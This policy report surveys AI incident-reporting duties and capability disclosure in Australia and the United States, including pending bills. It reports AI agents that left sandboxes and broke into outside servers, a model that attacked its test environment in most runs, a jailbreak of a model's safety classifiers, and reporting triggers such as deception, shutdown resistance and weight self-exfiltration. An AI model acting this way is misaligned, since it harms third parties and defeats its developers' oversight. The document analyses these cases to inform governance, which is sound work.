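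A survey of twenty jurisdictions broke a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to someone who doesn't file. As of 30 July 2026, ten of the jurisdictions had no domestic duty to report serious AI incidents, though EU law supplied one in France and Germany. Only three provisions in the sample stated both a deadline and a consequence for not filing. Two were European, and the third applied to Brazil's courts.

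Most other reporting duties are part of systems that governments built for other purposes. Korea has binding rules for AI developers, but its incident reporting duty is in guidelines for the financial sector. A bank must report certain AI incidents to the financial supervisor, but the company that built the bank's model has no equivalent duty. Israel's reporting provisions apply to regulated financial bodies and others that use AI. In India, the duty applies to online intermediaries, which may have to report certain illegal material and can lose legal protection if they fail to act.

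One practical advantage of these channels is that banks and their supervisors already know each other. But a channel built for banks will mostly carry incidents at banks, and it will miss those involving an experimental agent that no bank has bought. The supervisor may also have no power to question the AI developer. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU where the law already required providers to report serious AI incidents.

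The study's findings on Australia fit the Medicare case. Australia had 45 provisions across the four areas of AI governance it examined, but only two concerned serious incident reporting, and the guidance for developers was not binding. Because the study used the OECD's definition of a serious incident, it also looked for duties triggered by harm. The Medicare breach caused little known harm, so even a duty that matched the definition might not have covered it.

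The UK also lacks mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. In November a House of Commons committee listed this among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

### What Australia plans to require

On 24 September, the day the public learned of the breach, the government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. On 12 October, before issuing its final report, the parliamentary committee recommended in a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that developers track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

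On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies operating in Australia notify it "rapidly" of incidents. A new regulator would enforce the duty with significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" a mandatory reporting duty with time limits. The duty would cover "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so it could apply to an agent that evades its developer's controls without breaking into anything.

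Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, notes that the government had not defined a frontier company or a notifiable incident, or specified a timeframe for "rapidly". The committee's final report, published by 2 December, makes 46 recommendations. It again calls for clear deadlines, along with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. None of this changes current law, and the government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027.

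The review also suggested creating a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company could commit it by failing to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by a model it had developed. The federal police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare breach and had not opened an investigation. A prosecution for failure to prevent would depend on the company's precautions. Its own incident reports might be the best account of these, so lawmakers have to decide how prosecutors and regulators may use them.

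### Protection for those who report

Aviation is the usual model for protecting people who report incidents, but its protection is narrower than AI companies might hope. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake can send a report to NASA and get back a dated slip as proof. If the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

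Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately. Under American law, the board's conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, but its investigators' factual reports can. The families of people killed in a crash can still sue the airline.

A ten-day rule would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 21 August, a deadline it would have missed by almost three weeks. The breach resembles an accident more than a near miss, because the agent had already entered somebody else's server. A closer match for the pilot is an engineer who reports that an agent has left its sandbox before it reaches anyone outside. Protecting that engineer from punishment would encourage early warnings and weaken accountability only slightly. That protection is not a reason to spare her employer a penalty for a completed attack.

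The United States also protects companies that share technical details of cyber threats, such as an attacker's internet address or method of entry, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that follows the Act's rules, which include removing certain personal information, cannot be sued for sharing those details. Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, at first for only a few months. The Act protects only the sharing, so it would not protect a developer from a claim over its own agent's attack, even if the developer shared the attack's technical traces.

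CIRCIA would protect the report more strongly. Once its duties take effect, courts could not admit a report as evidence, and regulators could not base enforcement on information they obtained solely from it. Both could still use the company's ordinary server logs. NIS2 provides only that notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability, a protection similar to the no-admission clause in the EU's Code of Practice.

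The argument for such protection is that a company facing fines and lawsuits has a reason to stay silent, and the Medicare case makes it look strong. After OpenAI sent an email about a breach that the victim might never have discovered, the Prime Minister publicly rebuked the company and it faced a parliamentary hearing. A less candid company would probably have avoided both. However, OpenAI reported the breach without any promise of protection, while it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. Protection, like the proposals for leniency in the EU, would also do little to persuade a company to report if it is confident nobody will find out.

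Opponents reply that immunity weakens accountability, because a careless company could avoid the penalty for every attack by reporting it promptly, without spending anything on a better sandbox.

Australia already limits how officials can use some information that organisations volunteer about cyber incidents affecting them. The committee wants to extend this protection to AI companies. Its October letter concerned voluntary disclosures, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) says the protection proposed in the final report would cover information that companies are required to provide. Regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. The government has agreed to explore such protections but has not committed to a design.

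The scope of the protection depends on what "independently" means. Suppose a regulator reads a developer's report, asks the victim for its server logs and finds proof of the attack there. The logs are separate evidence, but the regulator would not have known to ask for them without the report. If the protection also covers evidence found because of the report, it gives developers almost full immunity for unprompted attacks, since the developer is often the only party that knows about them. If it covers only the report itself, a company's lawyers may see little benefit in it.

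The narrower protection is still the better choice. It lets a company describe what happened without having its report used against it, while regulators can punish carelessness that they can prove from other evidence. It should end if a company delays reporting what it knows, as OpenAI did for 30 days, because the protection is meant to encourage reports while the victim can still use them.

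## Telling governments about dangerous cyber capabilities

OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a break-in almost three months after it happened. A developer can disclose a model's capabilities before any attack, but to do so it has to call its own product dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such disclosures in 2026, though CNA found no broad federal law that required them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

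On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not put it on general sale. Willison (2026), an independent commentator on AI, reported that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking ability. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

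Anthropic gave access to the model only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven other organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

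For everyone else, Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's tests and their results, and a long technical account of how the model finds and repairs flaws. Readers could see how Anthropic had tested the model but could not repeat the tests. They also had to take most of the "thousands" of flaws on trust, because nobody can safely publish a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it.

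The partners provided some better evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that they had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners were examining their own software and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, though the total comes from Anthropic.

The same post announced about 150 new members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part of security work. A few months' warning helps a water company much less if it needs a year to replace its software.

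Anthropic chose which organisations received the head start, using sensible criteria such as how many people an attack on each one could affect. It also required members to meet security standards, because every extra user makes a leak more likely. But a hospital outside the programme knew only that a dangerous model existed. A government that receives a capability report can at least consider who needs protection without thinking about who might become a customer.

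### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its 2 June post, Anthropic also wrote that a general release of such a model would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed. A week later it released such a model to the public, Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards. A small number of Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Readers of the earlier post had reason to be surprised, although Anthropic had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

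Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private groups had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 9 June, the day of the release, the head of AISI's testing team announced "substantial progress" towards one. His team had partly defeated the safeguards within hours of getting access and got further over two more days.

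At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a narrow jailbreak. It argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason, because the same standard applied to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a fair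 and transparent process for doing so.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that its most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to makers of computer chips that sell to China. This order applied to every foreigner in the world, and Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that officials were singling the company out. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true without seeing the order or the reasons for it.

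Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including a small one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon had found a real gap in the safeguards but no new danger. An independent tester would need Amazon's full report to repeat the comparison.

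Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Officials lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

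Anthropic promised in the same post to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and let them read its reports on attackers before publication. No statute requires any of this, but the promises were not entirely voluntary, because Anthropic had just lost two products for 18 days.

The episode also shows that a confidential warning can go badly wrong when nobody has agreed what counts as serious. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first of these. A shared scale would have given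 officials a better basis for responding than a choice between ignoring the report and ordering a recall, though it would not have bound the Commerce Department.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures its models against a policy of its own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

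- It can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, real and critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met this standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

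A developer can warn that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability before it has enough evidence to say that a model has one, so the weaker claim is useful for an early warning. NIST's workshop slides caution against reporting deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. OpenAI avoided that problem by giving a provisional warning first and its full assessment 25 days later. A law could require the same two steps, much as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents.

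OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the full assessment on 1 September and declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted in the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

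This is strong evidence that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands, but the evidence that OpenAI had made it safe to sell is weaker. When testers tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's other defences would have to stop the remaining requests, roughly one in twelve.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without their usual cyber safeguards, which makes the comparison fairly informative. But the environment was simulated, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere.

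OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give its most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also warns that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Axios also reports that Astra was the first model from any company to pose a critical risk, but OpenAI claimed only that it was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Anthropic does not use OpenAI's scale, and its Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-days by April, might have met the first condition. A government that relied on the companies' own thresholds could not tell which of the two models was more dangerous.

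OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra within a day, but the public did not learn until late August about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face breach. Companies probably find it easier to say that a product is extraordinarily powerful than to say that their staff missed an alert. OpenAI acted responsibly in making both announcements about Astra, but it was also telling customers that it had built something remarkable. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to work better for capabilities than for failures, though companies may sometimes overstate capabilities.

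### What Washington asks developers to disclose

The US government once made some capability reports compulsory. In July 2023 the Biden administration began collecting voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and in October it issued an executive order that the White House (2024) later described as building on them. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how they were protecting the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release their models.

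President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If it had survived, it would probably have required Anthropic and OpenAI to report on all the models discussed here while the models were still in training. Officials would have learned about the models' hacking ability from the companies' test results, but only if the companies had tested for it.

Voluntary testing continued. Anthropic says that by June 2026 it had worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such tests, including those on Fable 5's old and new safeguards. CAISI gets access to a model only if the company agrees, and a company that declines has no obligation to give CAISI anything.

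On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that expanded this approach. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. It also required them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered.

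BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of one that Trump rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order expressly avoids creating a licensing or approval system and requires officials to protect companies' confidential information.

The administration finished the framework in August and chose not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that the public did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the government's "trusted partners" were. A small developer might not know whether its model was covered. Classifying the test questions makes sense, because otherwise they could end up in training data. The reason for keeping the participation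 rules secret is less clear.

The framework may not stay as voluntary as it looks. Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that the order sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that this could become the basis for closer oversight. Officials can also apply pressure informally. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time the government was negotiating with Anthropic over the export controls. A company may find such requests hard to refuse after seeing a rival lose its best product.

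On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

Each signatory agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. It also agreed to set up an internal team to check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and send their reports to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or choose the test methods.

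None of those reports has to leave the company. If Astra's test results had arrived a month after the Accord, OpenAI could have honoured it by telling its auditor and directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, fairly sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". But the Accord acknowledges that its steps might one day become law, and several bills in Congress would require companies to report capabilities.

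| Federal arrangement | What a developer discloses | Who receives it | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Large training runs, protection of weights, results of safety tests | Federal government | No |
| Testing with CAISI | Access to a model for agreed tests | CAISI | Yes |
| Framework under the order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to a covered model | Government evaluators | Yes |
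| White House Accord, September 2026 | Reports from internal teams and outside evaluators | The developer's own board committee | Yes |

Some companies have voluntarily promised to notify the government, but most of these promises are vague. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared them in late 2025. Google said it would "aim to share" information if a model posed a material risk to public safety that the company had not reduced. Anthropic promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard, under a policy that it has since rewritten. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI later published the most explicit capability warning of 2026, which suggests that the wording of these policies matters less than one might expect.

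### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers also have reason to tell one another what they find, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on its rivals' models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body.

The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, and the slides from the NIST workshop divide its information into three categories:

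- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses** are flaws that someone could exploit to undermine a model's safety or security. Amazon's method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards is an example.
- **Threats** concern attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A developer might warn the others that a criminal group was trying to steal model weights, and describe the signs to look for.
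- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as Astra's skill at finding and exploiting zero-days.

The Forum has no role in mandatory incident reporting, so a government may never hear about a problem that members discuss there. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their worst discoveries or mostly routine ones.

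Commercial rivalry probably affects the three categories differently. A company loses little by warning others about a thief, and the warning may prevent an attack that would embarrass the whole industry. News of an unreleased model's capabilities would help competitors much more, so members will probably share the most about threats and the least about capabilities. Yet capabilities are what a government most needs to hear about early.

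### How much to publish

The case for publishing capability results in full is that companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate them. Frightening results attract customers and investors, while reassuring ones help a company release its product. If a developer published its test materials and the model's complete answers, independent researchers could look for mistakes and decide whether a label such as "Critical" was justified. In the dispute over Fable 5, they could have determined within days whether weaker models matched what Amazon had found.

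Publishing full details would also help attackers, and waiting for a fix only partly solves this. Amazon's technique became much less dangerous to describe once Anthropic's new classifier was blocking it. But a fix doesn't help if attackers can learn a general skill from the details, such as how to get better attacks out of any model.

Publication can also spoil the tests. OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench with a private version because it suspected that Astra had already been exposed to the answers. If companies published every test question, the tests would soon measure memorization instead of ability, and rivals would learn how those companies find and improve valuable abilities.

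Announcing only that a capability exists is less dangerous than it may seem. The news that Mythos Preview could find thousands of software flaws may have encouraged rivals to build something similar and thieves to try to steal the model, but it did not enable anyone without access to the model to find those flaws. Banks and hospitals could respond to the news by fixing old software sooner.

A confidential report to government avoids most of these problems. Officials can read the sensitive details, run their own tests and warn the operators of a power grid before the public hears anything. However, the NSA, which decides which models the June framework covers, spies on foreign computer networks and helps defend American ones, so it may benefit from leaving a newly discovered flaw unrepaired. Secrecy also hides official mistakes. In June 2026 the government recalled a product worldwide because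 of a report the public could not see, and most of what is known about its reasons comes from the company it acted against.

Confidential reports to the US government do little for other countries either. Australia might have protected its health portal better if it had known early what OpenAI's agents could do, but the American arrangements don't entitle it to a warning.

A public summary with sensitive details removed is the best of these options for most purposes, provided that the company isn't free to omit whatever it likes. *Path to Astra* shows how much a summary can safely contain. It defines the threshold, gives the size and purpose of a new test, includes comparisons with an earlier model, and warns that some results came from models running without their usual safeguards. It leaves out the flaws themselves. Readers can see why OpenAI reached its conclusion, though they must still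 trust that OpenAI ran the tests properly.

An outside tester can supply some of the missing assurance without publishing anything dangerous. AISI told the public that skilled testers had made progress against Fable 5's safeguards and how long it had taken them, which usefully corrected Anthropic's more confident account. CAISI's view is less useful because it reached the public through Anthropic, which said that CAISI researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". They may well have thought so, but readers cannot see what else CAISI found or whether it attached conditions.

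The sensible arrangement is for a company to give government testers its full results, publish a summary, and let the testers say publicly whether the summary is fair. The company would give up very little secrecy, since the testers could confirm or dispute a claim without describing any attack. This would require a government willing to contradict a developer in public, and testers who could do so without losing access to the developer's next model.

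## Federal reporting bills in the US Congress

American developers can mostly decide what to tell the federal government about a dangerous model. Several bills in Congress would require them to report to the Commerce Department, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Earlier proposals were more modest. In September 2024, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The bill, which never became law, would have directed NIST to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and consider a voluntary system for reporting incidents. In early 2025, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology set out what a standard, mandatory report should contain. The same year, Alejandro Ortega proposed a national-security regime under which companies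 would notify a government agency of incidents after releasing a frontier model. A duty that begins at release would be poorly suited to the Hugging Face breach, because most of the agents ran a model that OpenAI never released.

The 2026 proposals go further. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the House in June. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft's main provisions but gives no penalties, confidentiality rule or deadline for developers' own reports. The summary takes its coverage thresholds from a policy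 framework Anthropic published in June, so the thresholds in the draft may differ.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that Commerce designates | Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
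| Trigger | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of weights, some near misses | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception | Major safety incidents; for outside evaluators, an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline | 7 days, or less for an imminent or ongoing risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours for evaluators |
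| Recipient | Commerce, which tells congressional leaders within 48 hours in the gravest cases | Commerce and any state attorney general who opts in; police for the 24-hour report | Commerce |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records laws; barred as evidence against the developer | Limited access inside Commerce; no express public-records exemption for incident reports | Not in the summary |
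| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | Not in the summary |
| Effect on state law | No general displacement | Displaces state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Displaces some state laws on the same subjects |

### What a developer would have to report

Moran's bill would let Commerce decide which developers to cover by setting thresholds, within 180 days of enactment, for models that could threaten national security or public safety. The thresholds need not depend on computing power, so Commerce could include a small model trained for hacking, which SB 53 does not cover. But developers cannot yet tell whether the bill would apply to them.

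The bill's list of reportable activity is long:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without permission
- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out
- capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure
- capabilities that could materially help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
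- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security
- any of the above that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only through luck or somebody else's actions

Commerce could add to the list by regulation. Nothing on it requires a death, an injury or a minimum loss.

If Commerce had already designated Astra, the duty to report capabilities would probably have required OpenAI to report by 13 August 2026, a week after it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI announced this well before that deadline, so the duty would matter more for a company that preferred to say nothing. However, the seven days run from when a developer knows or reasonably believes that the reportable activity "has occurred". Unlike a break-in, which occurs at a particular time, a capability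 may emerge over weeks of tests, and the bill doesn't define when a suspicion becomes a reasonable belief.

The list could also produce a very large number of reports. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the systems around one of OpenAI's simulated tests, and each attempt might count as a reportable incident. The bill excludes behaviour that appears solely because of an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't suggest it would act the same way in production. Developers would often have to report when unsure. But the bill directs Commerce to avoid duplication, so officials could let a developer cover many similar attempts in one report.

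The FRONTIER Act borrows SB 53's four categories but would make two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, reportable even if nobody was hurt. It leaves the deception category unchanged, including the condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk" that caused so much difficulty in California. The bill's definition of property includes intangible property, so stolen data would probably count towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage, though a fall in the victim's share price would not.

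The 72-hour deadline is also much shorter than the sponsors first proposed. Their June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The 72 hours start once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off a conclusion about whether an incident occurred. If what an OpenAI team noticed in late May amounted to loss of control, the 72 hours under the FRONTIER bill would have started seven weeks before the company linked its agents to Hugging Face.

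FRONTIER covers capabilities separately. Developers would publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Large developers would also normally send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, so Commerce would be slow to learn about a model like Astra.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside evaluator. The evaluator would assess the developer's precautions at least every six months and send its findings to Commerce and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, much as in Anthropic's draft. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, so the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described could continue. Evaluators would also be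 immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a large developer is testing how well an unreleased model writes software. The model breaks into an outside payroll company and copies the records of 40,000 employees. The developer finds the break-in in its logs on Monday morning and stops the model. Nobody is hurt, and the payroll company loses $3 million.

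Under Moran's bill, the developer would have to report by the following Monday, because the model obtained unauthorised access to a system. The exclusion for evaluations would not apply, because the test was of programming rather than hacking. The main uncertainty is whether Commerce had designated the model. If Commerce covers every model above a certain level of capability, the duty applies before release. If it lists models by name, it might not have known about this one, and the duty would not apply to a model it had not listed.

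Under FRONTIER, the developer would probably have to report by Thursday morning. The incident fits "loss of control" better than the other categories, but the bill doesn't define the term. The developer could argue that it never lost control, because it stopped the model as soon as it looked at the logs. It might also argue that Congress had only released models in mind, because the preemption clause mentions loss of control over "a deployed model". This second argument is weak, because developers must state in every incident report whether the incident involved internal use. The sponsors could settle both points by listing unauthorised access to an outside system as a trigger for reporting.

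Anthropic's draft is the hardest to apply. The developer must report "major safety incidents", which might include the break-in. The evaluator's 72-hour duty probably would not apply, since the draft allows a model to be blocked only if it poses a near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents leading AI companies have recently disclosed came close to that threshold.

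Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as FRONTIER and two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it would probably not have covered that breach either. It covers only systems that a company offers to others. Incidents must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

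Neither House reporting bill requires the developer to tell the payroll company. Commerce might pass on a warning, and Moran's bill expressly lets officials use reports to reduce risks to public safety. But a national-security office might not consider a theft of payroll records urgent, and the payroll company could remain unaware, as Services Australia was in August. A duty to notify the victim would fit easily into either bill.

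The bills also differ in what happens if the payroll company sues. Moran's bill would keep the report, and anything written solely to prepare it, out of court. No government could use the information to punish the developer, except for violating the reporting law itself. The payroll company could still win with evidence that it "obtained independently of the report", such as its own server logs. This is close to the protection CIRCIA offers for reports of cyberattacks, and it seems reasonable in exchange for early warning. But the protection does not depend on reporting promptly, so a developer that waited three months would apparently keep it.

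FRONTIER contains no such protection. Commerce would have to limit access to the report, but a court could order the developer to produce a copy. The bill expressly exempts evaluators' reports, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal public-records law. Commerce might still withhold much of an incident report as a trade secret. A developer's lawyers would probably protect their client by writing as little as Commerce's rules allowed, which would make the reports less useful to others.

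### Who could stop a model

After the government cut off access to Fable 5 in June, LawAI argued that the order had in practice created a licensing system and that federal legislation was urgently needed. The proposals mostly agree that someone should be able to halt a model in an emergency, but differ on whether a judge must approve first.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, starting when the developer received it. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and Commerce would then have 30 days to justify the order. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the provisional order until Commerce issued a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Anyone who defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and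 a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules would have improved on the government's treatment of Fable 5 in some respects. Anthropic would have received written reasons, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period without publication or ordinary court review. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the process as the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, could argue that this restriction on their powers did not apply.

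Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement after its experience with Fable 5. The safeguard is still valuable, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The draft could perhaps let Commerce act first, as long as it had to get a judge's approval within a few days.

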